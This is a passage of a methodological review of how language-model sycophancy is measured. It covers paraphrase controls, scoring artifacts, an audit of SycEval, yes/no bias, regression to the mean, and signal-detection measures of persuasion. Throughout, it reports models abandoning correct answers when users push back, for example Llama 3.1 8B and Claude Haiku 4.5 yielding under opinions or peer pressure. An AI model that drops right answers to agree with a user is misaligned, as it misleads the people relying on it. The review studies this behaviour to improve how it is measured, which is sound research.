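| Flips after a change in point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Flips after moving the instructions | 39.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 22.5% |

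The persuasion cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts, only 3.3 percentage points more than the surface edits did and far fewer than moving the instructions did. Without those comparisons, the full 10.8% would have looked like the effect of persuasion.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits had no effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, but the first row of the table overstates that inconsistency. It counts a dispute as inconsistent if any of three runs on the unedited text differed, whereas a flip is a single new verdict that differs from the majority of those three. Another run on the unedited text would differ from the majority on roughly a third to two thirds as many disputes, or about 3 to 6%. GPT-4.1's flip rate after surface edits is higher than even the overstated figure. Surface edits probably did change some verdicts, and a few of those changes may have been justified,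 since a removed sentence can contain relevant information.

Paraphrases have the same weakness. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that every model it tested was less accurate on paraphrased questions than on the originals, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Rewordings that preserve meaning and difficulty should raise accuracy about as often as they lower it. A fall in every model suggests that some paraphrases were harder or changed the meaning, or that the models had seen the originals in training. Researchers should check paraphrases for these problems before using them as a control.

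### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Much of the early concern about wording came from formatting experiments. Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that format changes that preserved meaning could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. Later work found that a good part of such swings came from how researchers scored the answers.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions under 12 prompt templates. One common method, log-likelihood scoring, takes the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. This can miss the answer the model would have given if it had written a reply in its own words. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under this method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and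 a second model graded them, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A rule-based scorer did as well as the grading model on mathematics, where it could recognize equivalent expressions, so the problem was rigid matching rather than the use of rules.

Accuracy can stay the same while many answers flip, as when a template turns 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. On 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. For a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling didn't cause these differences. Better scoring removes most of the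 wording problem for a benchmark that reports average accuracy, but a persuasion test counts individual flips, so it still needs the paraphrase control.

### An audit of SycEval

Wording can also differ between two conditions that a study compares. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) presented objections either after the model had answered (in-context) or with the question, before any answer (preemptive). Each type had four strengths, from a bare objection to one with a fabricated citation. On mathematics problems, models were sycophantic in 61.75% of preemptive cases and 56.52% of in-context cases, a difference the study attributed to timing. It found no significant difference on medical questions.

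Gupta and colleagues noticed that the two objections differed in more than timing. At the two weakest strengths, the in-context version said only that the model was wrong and asked whether it was sure, while the preemptive version had to name an answer because the model hadn't given one yet. To separate timing from naming, they added an in-context objection that names an answer, which SycEval lacked. Comparing it with the original in-context objection shows the effect of naming an answer. It can also be compared with the preemptive objection, since both name an answer.

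The main measure was the follow rate, the share of replies that end on the answer the user is arguing for. The user argued for a wrong answer when the model had been right and for the right answer when it had been wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, the follow rate was 28.2% after the original in-context objection, 77.1% after the new one and 44.0% after the preemptive one. SycEval's comparison of the preemptive objection with the original in-context one would give 15.8 points more following when the objection comes early. That difference combines a 48.9-point increase from naming an answer with a 33.1-point decrease from objecting early.

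| Model and task | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early, with naming fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The timing effect reversed in three of the five cases. The free-text tests give the most direct evidence about naming because they used SycEval's own questions and strength levels. For Llama, naming an answer added 49.5 points at the weakest strength and 47.5 at the next. At the two highest strengths, where SycEval's in-context objection already names an answer, naming it again made no significant difference.

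A higher follow rate doesn't always mean that the model gave up more correct answers. On multiple choice, Qwen3-4B lost 2.0% of its correct answers after the original in-context objection and 1.0% after one that named an answer. Its follow rate rose because it corrected more of its wrong answers when the user supplied the right one, 42.4% compared with 13.8% before. The other two models lost more correct answers when the user named a wrong one, and Llama's losses rose from 29.3% to 59.2%.

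The comparison with naming fixed doesn't completely isolate timing either. In the multiple-choice version, the preemptive prompt asks why the named answer is the answer, while the in-context prompt says the user thinks the model is wrong. In free text, the preemptive prompt says the user has seen the answer claimed somewhere, which attributes the claim to a third party instead of the user. *BASIL* (Atwell et al., 2025) tests that difference directly. The reversal shows that SycEval's explanation was wrong for these models, but wording and attribution may have contributed to the reversal.

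### Moving one instruction

In the audit's other experiment, described earlier, the user's objection contained a fabricated argument. The experiment moved the instruction "Reply with only the single letter of your answer", which makes replies easy to grade, from the objection into the question. This made Qwen2.5-3B cave more often (by 19.0 points) and Qwen3-4B less often (by 7.8 points).

Neither change is well supported on its own. When Qwen2.5-3B is measured on all 42 of its items instead of the 36 it shares with Qwen3-4B, its change falls to 14.3 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.085). The paper gives two p-values for Qwen3-4B's change, 0.017 in one place and 0.10 in another. The 26.8-point difference between the two models is better evidence (p = 0.0059). It remains significant after correcting for the paper's six main tests, but not after correcting for all 41 of its comparisons.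 The two instructions also differed slightly in wording, though this alone seems unlikely to explain why the models moved in opposite directions.

The free-text version fixed the wording problem by moving SycEval's own instruction into the question without rewording it. With the instruction in the question, Llama 3.1 8B followed the user 5.1 percentage points less often (p = 0.0025) and abandoned 42.8% of its correct answers instead of 54.7%. Qwen3-4B's rate of following the user changed by 0.7 points, and an equivalence test indicated that any real effect was within 4.5 points of zero.

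The instruction may matter because it limits what the model writes before settling on an answer. On multiple choice, Llama's median reply to the objection was one character long when the instruction was in the objection and 284 characters when it was in the question. But its caving rate was only 7.0 points lower with the longer replies, and the difference wasn't significant.

The audit tested only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to frontier models. The flaw in the comparison comes from SycEval's prompts, so it applies to any model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026) still uses SycEval's protocol, delivering each rebuttal both in context and preemptively. Researchers who compare those two conditions should first check whether the prompts in both name an answer.

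### Opposing opinions and bare challenges

Huang and Zhang tested whether models that give way to one kind of objection also give way to another. SycoLens has three lines in which the user states the opposite opinion, each more confident than the last, and three in which the user politely challenges the answer without offering another. Huang and Zhang ranked ten models by how much each line moved them, after subtracting the matched control. On average, the correlation between rankings was 0.82 between two opinion lines, 0.88 between two challenges, and −0.01 between an opinion line and a challenge.

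Claude Sonnet 5 flipped 25.5 points more often after an opposing opinion and 4.0 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 2.9 and 15.2. A leaderboard based on "I don't think your answer is right" would therefore be almost useless for predicting which models give in to "I'm fairly confident this was wrong." The two kinds of message differ both in whether they name an answer and in how they express confidence, so this result doesn't show that naming an answer caused the difference. Gupta's experiments make it likely that naming contributed.

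Models also don't always flip more often when the user is confident. The figures below are the percentage-point increases in flips after each of the three opinion lines.

| Model | "I lean toward thinking" | "I'm fairly confident" | "I'm certain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.2 | 39.8 | 21.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.6 | 14.4 | 10.8 |

These patterns could depend on how the user's lines are worded, so those lines need a paraphrase control as much as the question does. An earlier wording of the opinion line gave results within a point of the later one for eight of the ten models, but an earlier wording of the mild challenge changed Sonnet 5's result by 20.2 points. When Huang and Zhang reworded every line and used 80 new vignettes, the models still ranked differently under opinions than under challenges. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) ran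 a similar check on models that read images as well as text, with five kinds of pressure and four wordings of each. The standard deviation between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the standard deviation between wordings of the same kind. At that ratio, about a fifth of the variance between conditions would come from the choice of wording in a study that used one wording per kind of pressure.

The measured effect of a leading question also depends on the wording of the neutral control. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and measured how often they agreed with the user's pick. Adding "right?" to the user's claim reveals which answer the user wants, so Parikh compared it with three versions of a neutral question. On average, "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 points compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", by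 1.4 points when that question also named the other option, and by 17.0 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" For Claude Haiku 4.5, the drops were 19, 2 and 51 points.

Most of this variation came from the neutral questions, which the models agreed with 48%, 31% and 71% of the time. Haiku agreed with only 2% of the neutral questions that named both options, so "right?" could hardly lower its agreement further. Parikh avoids this problem by comparing two cues in the same sentence. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27.3 points more agreement than the version with "right?", and 103 of the 106 models agreed more with "maybe?". Some of this difference may be legitimate, since a model can reasonably agree that each of two names might be the better one.

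### Yes/no questions and a lean toward "no"

The answer format can change the results even when the user's message stays the same. The correlation of −0.01 comes from free replies that ended with a fixed line giving the verdict. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or no instead, the rankings under opinions and challenges were much more similar, with an average correlation of 0.65. Some effects also shrank, such as Haiku's increase in flips after a mild challenge, which fell from 21.7 points to 4.2.

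One reason is that user pressure made models say "no" more often, whatever "no" meant. To detect this, we can ask the question in two opposite phrasings. A consistent model that says "yes" to "Is Rome further north than New York?" says "no" to "Is New York further north than Rome?", so its two "yes" rates should add up to 100%. Huang and Zhang define the yes/no bias as the difference from that total,

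$$\beta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{first phrasing}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{second phrasing}) - 1.$$

Suppose a model favors Rome 60% of the time but leans toward "no" by 10 points in both phrasings. It says "yes" to Rome 50% of the time and to New York 30% of the time, so β is −20 points. Its measured support for Rome is 50% in the first phrasing and 70% in the second. Averaging the two gives 60%, so the bias cancels.

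The cancellation fails when one of the rates reaches 0% or 100%. In the next example, the model favors Rome 95% of the time both before and after a user argues for New York, but the argument gives it a 20-point lean toward "no".

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to "Is Rome further north?" | 95% | 75% |
| "Yes" to "Is New York further north?" | 5% | 0% |
| Support for Rome, first phrasing | 95% | 75% |
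| Support for Rome, second phrasing | 95% | 100% |
| Support for Rome, average | 95% | 87.5% |

The second "yes" rate would have to fall to −15% for the bias to cancel. Because it can't go below zero, the average still includes a false persuasion effect of 7.5 points, half of the missing 15. With the first phrasing alone, the false effect would be 20 points.

In SycoLens, β stayed within 6.6 points of zero on the moral questions when the user said nothing. Under pressure, it shifted clearly toward "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and user line, and toward "yes" in 9. The largest shift was 26.4 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6 after a user claimed to be certain. A test that used only one phrasing would include half of that shift, about 13 points, in its measure of persuasion.

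The model's lean toward "no" helps explain why the rankings came closer. In the phrasing where a flip is a "no", this lean looks like a flip whether the user states an opinion or merely objects. It can't inflate the flips in the phrasing where a flip is a "yes", and there the correlation between the two kinds of user line was 0.34 instead of 0.65. Huang and Zhang report both numbers as a range because they can't fully remove the bias.

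### Acquiescence bias in models

Human survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, a tendency called acquiescence bias, which one estimate puts at around 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for the same tendency by rephrasing legal classification tasks. A neutral question offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void", and other versions asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the first label applied. Braun concluded that in English the models leaned toward "no" regardless of what that answer meant, with no clear pattern in German or Polish.

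The English counts support only part of this. All five models rejected the first label more often when asked whether they agreed with it. But in the "disagree" version, "no" means that the first label applies, yet Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often models had chosen the second label. The "yes" rates for "agree" and "disagree" should add up to 100%. They total 98% for GPT-4o and between 120% and 130% for the other four models, so those four said "yes" too often. Confusion over the negative wording could explain some of this, since Gemma 2 27B answered the "disagree" question almost at random.

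Other studies suggest that the direction of the bias varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models were strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no". In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), some models said "yes" only 15 to 20% of the time when asked whether an action was wise, and mostly 9 to 26% of the time when asked the reverse. Researchers therefore have to measure the bias in each model, with and without the argument, rather than apply a standard correction.

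Even two balanced phrasings can miss a bias, because a "yes" is a word, a position in the list of options and a verdict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these by also varying which option came first and replacing the words with letters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had a β of −91 points when "yes" came first and about −49 when "no" came first. The average, −70, is the effect of the word. Each result differs from it by 21 points because of a preference for the last option. Huang notes that some of this model's data were missing.

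GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased on the yes/no questions, with a β of −8 points that wasn't clearly different from zero. But with neutral letters in balanced order, it had a 42-point bias toward whichever option affirmed the question. It tended to approve of an action when asked whether it approved, and to oppose the same action when asked whether it opposed it.

Free text avoids printed options. Huang had the models state a decision in their own words and used a second model to record which course of action they had chosen. Two recording models agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and the results correlated well with separate numerical ratings (a median of 0.87). This reliability depends on asking for a definite decision. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave models disputes with no instructions, and a fifth of the replies to unedited disputes reached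 no verdict. When two people sorted a sample of those free-form replies into the study's five categories, they agreed on only 66%.

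## Counting flips in both directions

In most persuasion tests, researchers argue against a model's answer and count how often the model gives it up. They don't count flips in the opposite direction, so some of what they measure as persuasion may be chance. They can address this much as they address a lean toward "no", by running the test both ways and comparing the results.

### Equal numbers but unequal rates

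Suppose a model picks option A with a probability of 80% on each of 100 two-option questions, and every answer is an independent draw. If we ask all the questions twice without giving an argument, the expected results are:

| First answer | Number | Second answer A | Second answer B | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| B | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |

Sixteen answers flip in each direction, so the totals stay at 80 and 20. The counts match because answering A and then B has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2, the same as answering B and then A. The flip rates still differ, because four times as many answers started at A.

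A study that keeps only the questions the model first answered A would therefore report a flip rate of 20%, and one that keeps only the B answers would report 80%, although nobody had tried to persuade the model. Both are examples of regression to the mean. When we select cases by a result that was partly luck, the next result tends to be closer to the average.

The equal-counts prediction still holds if the model is more certain about some questions than others, because it holds for each question separately. But the rates change. If the model always picks A on 50 questions and picks it 60% of the time on the other 50, it again gives 80 A answers at first. Only 12 answers now move each way, so the flip rates are 15% from A and 60% from B. The ratio between them is still four to one. In general, if $a$ is the share of first answers that are A, independent draws give

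$$\frac{\text{flip rate from B}}{\text{flip rate from A}} = \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) tracks changes in accuracy item by item in the Llama and Qwen model families. It found that low-accuracy items mostly improved and high-accuracy items mostly got worse. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, but it wouldn't explain why Llama became less accurate in physics and Qwen in law. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models gave in to a user's view more often when their original answer was wrong. The paper suggests that models are easier to sway when they lack confidence. That may be true, but a model that is usually right and sometimes varies its answers would show the same pattern without being swayed.

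These predictions assume fresh sessions. When the first answer stays in the transcript, the model may keep nearly all of its answers, and the expected 16 moves each way may fall to zero. The two counts may also differ without any argument, because a model that rereads its work may notice errors. If it has answered 800 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly, and it then abandons 1% of the right answers and corrects 10% of the wrong ones, it will lose 8 right answers and gain 20. Each direction therefore needs its own matched control.

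A visible answer doesn't always remove the regression either. In Huang and Zhang's controls, which had no user objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up its less common answer 27.4 points more often than its more common one on the same arithmetic problems.

### Gross and net change

Gross change is the number of answers that moved in either direction, and net change is the difference between the two directions. In the first example, gross change is 32 and net change is zero. Now suppose the model reads an argument for B before answering again, and 40 answers move from A to B while 6 move from B to A. Gross change is 46 and net change is 34. A study of the A answers alone would report that the argument flipped 40 out of 80, or 50%, but support for A fell by only 34 points. (McNemar's test can check whether two such counts differ by more than chance would explain.)

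Net change can also hide an effect. If an argument convinces the model on some questions and backfires on others, 20 answers might move each way. The net change would be zero, as in the control, but the gross change would be 40, compared with 32 in the control. A study should therefore report both figures and compare each with the control.

When a question has more than two options, we can also look at which option the model switched to. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open models that a group of other models unanimously favored a particular wrong option. When the models then gave up a correct MMLU answer, they switched to that option 83.6% of the time. The wrong option was chosen arbitrarily, so undirected changes should have spread evenly over the three wrong options. If the 16.4% of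 changes that went to the other two were undirected, about another 8% would have landed on the named option by chance. Roughly a quarter of the changes may therefore have had nothing to do with which option the group named.

### Arguing for each answer

In a symmetric design, the researcher runs the test once with an argument for A and once with an argument for B, keeping the author, length, tone and position the same. Let $p_0$ be the share of A answers without an argument, $p_A$ the share after the argument for A, and $p_B$ the share after the argument for B. Then

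$$D = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}, \qquad M = \frac{p_A + p_B}{2} - p_0.$$

$D$ measures how much the model responds to which side the argument takes, and $M$ measures movement that occurs whichever side it takes. If $p_0$ is 70%, $p_A$ is 82% and $p_B$ is 48%, $D$ is 17 points and $M$ is −5. A test that used only the argument for B would show an effect of 22 points, the 17 from $D$ plus five from $M$. Those five points could come from a lean toward "no", from the added text, or from support for A having less room to rise than to fall from 70%.

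Researchers can also argue against the model's own answer in one condition and for it in the other. Flips after an argument for the model's answer can't be due to persuasion toward its conclusion, so they show how often answers change for other reasons.

A third possibility is to compare arguments for true and false answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "unsupported yielding", where a model abandons a right answer after pushback that contains no new information, from "rational updating", where it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. The distinction is useful to developers, who want less of the first and more of the second. But the two tests differ in whether the user provides evidence as well as in the direction of the change, so comparing their rates doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

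A complete comparison of true and false arguments needs four conditions, because the model's first answer may be right or wrong and the argument may support the right answer or a wrong one. Most studies run only two of these, giving misleading arguments to models that were right and corrections to models that were wrong. They therefore measure the two flip rates on different questions, and the questions the model got wrong are probably harder.

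### Showing both arguments together

Another option is to show the model both arguments at once. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* did this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model configurations acted as judges. Each advocate had an equal chance of arguing for either party, so if the quality of the arguments had no effect on a judge, each would win half of its cases on average. The persuadability score is the average distance of the advocates' win rates from 50%, so a score of 0.10 means that the more successful advocate in each pair won 60% of the time on average.

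The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20. A low score could occur because the judge held a firm view of the case or because it couldn't tell which argument was better. To distinguish between these causes, the researchers also reversed the order of the arguments and, separately, gave each judge a single argument against the decision it had reached on the facts alone.

| Judge model | Persuadability, both arguments | Verdict changed when order reversed | Decision changed by one opposing argument |
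|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, larger thinking budget | 0.10–0.11 | 11.2% | 7% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.08–0.09 | 57.8% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.17–0.20 | 25.9% | 93% |

Gemini and GPT-5-nano look equally hard to persuade when given both arguments. When given only one, Gemini still kept its answer, whereas GPT-5-nano usually changed its answer. This suggests that GPT-5-nano's low score reflects an inability to compare arguments. (The Gemini figures in the last two columns come from version 3.1 because version 3 was no longer available.)

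The study concludes that reversing the order affected verdicts well beyond the models' usual inconsistency, but it measures that inconsistency by how often a model gave its most common verdict. The better baseline is how often two runs disagree. Without arguments, Gemini gave its most common verdict 92% of the time, so by the earlier repeat-disagreement formula, two runs could disagree up to 14.7% of the time. Reversing the order changed 11.2% of its verdicts, which could be noise. For GPT-5-nano, the limit is about 40%, and its verdicts changed more often than that, so the order probably did affect them.

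Showing both arguments leaves the model no single user opinion to agree with. Such an opinion can have a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger thinking budget, changed 11% of its decisions when it saw only the opposing argument, but 55% when the conversation also included its own earlier decision and the argument arrived as a user's reply. In experiments by Kumaran's group, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer less often when that answer was visible. The reply format, which suggests that the user disagrees, may therefore have outweighed any anchoring to the earlier decision in Claude.

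### Corrections and misleading arguments

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, introduced a test called DuET-PD. Nine models answered multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge or safety. The user then argued over three turns for the right answer if the model had been wrong, or for a plausible wrong answer if it had been right. The figures below are averages over seven kinds of message, measured after the third turn.

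| Model and subject | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 85.3% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Average of nine models, knowledge | 93.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o, safety | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Average of nine models, safety | 54.2% | 52.2% |

On the knowledge questions, Llama changed almost all of its right answers to wrong ones, but it also changed wrong answers to right ones almost as often, so its final answer nearly always matched the user's claim. On the safety questions, it changed to unsafe answers more often than to safe ones.

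The paper also reports that GPT-4o kept its correct answer in only 27.3% of knowledge cases, but this is a share of all questions, including the ones it got wrong at the start. GPT-4o answered 55.9% of questions correctly at first and lost 51.1% of those correct answers, so it kept 48.9% of them.

One of the seven messages only repeated a claim about which answer was correct, so it serves as a bare-conclusion control in both directions. For the two OpenAI models, this message corrected 78.1% of wrong answers and overturned 32.2% of right ones. Adding evidence raised these rates by 7.7 and 8.7 percentage points, respectively. The models responded to the evidence, but it helped false claims at least as much as true ones. For the seven open models, adding evidence made the messages slightly less effective in both directions.

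Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with four small open models. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again with its first answer still visible. The baseline was a mixed group in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their initially right answers, up 47.3 points from 15.6% at baseline. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their initially wrong answers, up 18.8 points from 32.7%.

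Qu's group points out that the peers gave no reasons and that the questions the models first got wrong were probably harder. The mixed-group baseline is also a problem because half of the group already supported the right answer, which encouraged corrections and discouraged errors. Changing to an all-correct group added only three votes for the right answer, while changing to an all-wrong group took three votes away from it and gave one wrong answer at least five more. For example, all-correct groups corrected 98.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and all-wrong groups overturned 95.5% of its right ones, so it was about equally easy to move either way. Measured from the mixed baseline, however, corrections rose by 42.6 points and overturned answers by 91.4. Under unanimous groups, the other three models did lose right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, so for them the conclusion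 holds in a weaker form.

### Can noise explain the difference between facts and morals?

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on two-option questions, with and without a note saying that experts or most respondents favored one option. Its main measure is compliance asymmetry, the rate at which notes favoring the right option corrected wrong answers divided by the rate at which notes favoring the wrong option overturned right ones. On factual questions, notes corrected 40.2% of wrong answers and overturned 31.8% of right ones, and the asymmetry averaged 1.58. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%, and the asymmetry averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models filter social pressure on factual questions by whether it favors the right answer, but not on moral questions.

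However, the measure depends on how often the models' first answers were right. By the equal-counts formula, independent draws give an asymmetry of $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is now the share of first answers that were right. The models averaged 69.1% on the factual questions and 50.3% on the moral ones. Applying the formula to each model and averaging the results gives 2.7 and 1.0, respectively. Noise alone would therefore produce a higher asymmetry on the factual questions, and would also make it rise with accuracy, as Kim and Flanigan found.

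A model that can't tell true notes from false ones could produce nearly all of these averages. It might follow the note 25% of the time, answer again as if the note weren't there 22% of the time, and otherwise keep its first answer. If its new answers are right 69.1% of the time, it will correct 25 + 22 × 0.691 = 40.2% of its wrong answers.

| | Factual, corrected | Factual, lost | Moral, corrected | Moral, lost |
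|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Flanigan's averages | 40.2% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Imagined model | 40.2% | 31.8% | 36.1% | 35.9% |

This doesn't prove that the real models behave this way. Individual models differed widely from the averages: GPT-4o lost 13.1% of its right moral answers and GPT-4o-mini lost 68.2%. The notes also clearly affected some answers that noise would rarely change, since models lost 41.2% of the right moral answers they had given a probability above 90%. But the contrast between factual and moral questions isn't good evidence of a difference in judgment until someone measures how often answers change in a second run without a note.

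The moral accuracy raises a further doubt, because all nine models were close to chance, including GPT-4o at 48.6%. If a model's moral judgments are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, there is no reason to expect it to favor notes that agree with those labels, even if it evaluates the notes carefully.

### Correcting an error or giving in

Huang and Zhang found a way to keep regression to the mean out of such comparisons. Their arithmetic problems describe two counters that a program updates over many rounds, and ask whether one of them ends above or below a threshold. They compared how readily a model abandoned wrong and right answers, separately for problems it usually got right and problems it usually got wrong, and then averaged the two differences:

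$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(w_1 - r_1) + (w_2 - r_2)\big].$$

Here $w$ and $r$ are the rates at which the model abandons wrong and right answers. The subscript 1 marks problems it usually gets right, and 2 marks those it usually gets wrong. If the model answers at random with an 80% chance of being right on the first set, it abandons 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, a difference of +60 points. On a second set with a 20% chance of being right, the difference is −60. The two differences average to zero, as they should for a model that is only redrawing its answers. This cancellation assumes that the model favors its usual answer equally strongly in both sets.

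For Claude Sonnet 4.6, $\tau$ was +51.1 points when the user confidently stated the opposite opinion and +65.2 after a mild objection, so Sonnet dropped far more wrong answers than right ones under pressure. Most of the change came from replies in which Sonnet wrote out a new calculation. When the user stated the opposite opinion, these replies contributed 29.7 points to the increase in flips, compared with 2.2 points from replies without visible calculation.

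Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, abandoning right answers more readily than wrong ones ($\tau$ = −16.5 points under the opposing opinion). Most of its flips came from replies without visible calculation, and 98% of those replies changed the answer. Haiku may have done some calculation that didn't appear in the text, but its changes in those replies didn't favor the correct answer.

Sonnet often rechecked its work when the user objected, so counting every flip as sycophancy would misclassify its corrections. Those corrections aren't evidence of a content effect either, because the user gave no reasons. A model that moves toward the truth may be responding to its own new calculation, so a study of persuasion still needs a placebo text in both directions.

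### Readiness to change and ability to discriminate

A model can lose fewer right answers by judging arguments better or by rejecting more of them, good or bad. Psychologists make a similar distinction in memory tests, where a person says whether they have seen an item before. In the signal detection model that *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses for this task, each item produces a feeling of familiarity that varies at random, and the person says "yes" when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases "yes" answers to both old and new items. Only a larger gap between the familiarity of old and new items makes the person better at telling them apart.

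For persuasion, let $H$ be the flip rate after arguments for correct answers and $F$ the flip rate after arguments for incorrect ones. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* applies to a model's decisions about whether to act, are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(50\%)$ is 0, $z(80\%)$ is 0.84 and $z(20\%)$ is −0.84. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the model separates correct arguments from incorrect ones. The criterion $c$ measures the model's overall tendency to keep its answer, and a negative value means that the model changes its answer readily.

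Suppose model X flips after 80% of correct arguments and 60% of incorrect ones, while model Y flips after 40% and 10%. For X, $d'$ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 and $c$ is −0.55. For Y, $d'$ is −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03 and $c$ is 0.77. Y accepts half as many corrections as X, but it is better at distinguishing correct arguments from incorrect ones. If Y had the same $c$ as X and kept its own $d'$, the signal detection model predicts that Y would flip after about 86% of correct arguments and 51% of incorrect ones, which is better than X on both counts.

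Counting flips in both directions helps interpret attempts to make models harder to mislead. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, argued early on that researchers should test both directions, because models trained only to resist also rejected good corrections. Tan and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one to resist misleading arguments and another to resist them and also accept corrections.

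Hussain and Nielbo used prompts instead. Their strongest earlier method, Reflection, raised the share of correct MMLU answers that models kept by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. All five prompts that required an immediate answer had a similar tradeoff. The exception was asking the models to reason step by step before answering, which improved both rates on subjects where they could work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. On subjects that depend on recall, it made no clear difference to either rate. The values of $d'$ and $c$ below are calculated from the published averages.

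| Model and condition | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on safety, original | 71.7% | 94.2% | −1.00 | −1.07 |
| Trained to resist | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.22 | 2.36 |
| Trained to resist and accept | 70.3% | 14.0% | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| 23 models on MMLU, no added instruction | 59.6% | 25.1% | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Reflection prompt | 44.3% | 17.2% | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 23 models on derivable subjects, no added instruction | 62.9% | 29.3% | 0.87 | 0.11 |
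| Reasoning first | 72.5% | 22.1% | 1.37 | 0.09 |

The Llama trained to resist had almost stopped changing its answers, so a test that used only misleading arguments would rank it as the best of the three versions. Reflection raised $c$ and slightly lowered $d'$, while reasoning raised $d'$ and barely changed $c$. Showing this difference is probably the most useful thing the two measures add to a pair of flip rates.

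However, $d'$ doesn't remove regression to the mean. The model at the start of this section, which answers at random and is right 80% of the time, corrects 80% of its wrong answers and changes 20% of its right ones to wrong. Its $d'$ is 1.68, higher than any value in the table, even though it was given no argument. Researchers should also calculate $d'$ for the no-argument control, or give each model both kinds of argument on every question. Training can also change which questions a model initially gets wrong. Llama's initial accuracy on the safety questions rose from 72% to about 90% in both trained versions, so their corrections come from a smaller and perhaps harder set.

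The formulas also fail when a flip rate is 0% or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognize AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds half a flip to the count and one to the number of trials. If a model flips on all 20 questions, the corrected rate is 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

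Even with usable rates, sensitivity and criterion may not be separate properties of a language model. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and found that temperature affected both. Two models tested at different temperatures could therefore differ in $d'$ because of temperature alone.

### Unequal arguments and unknown answers

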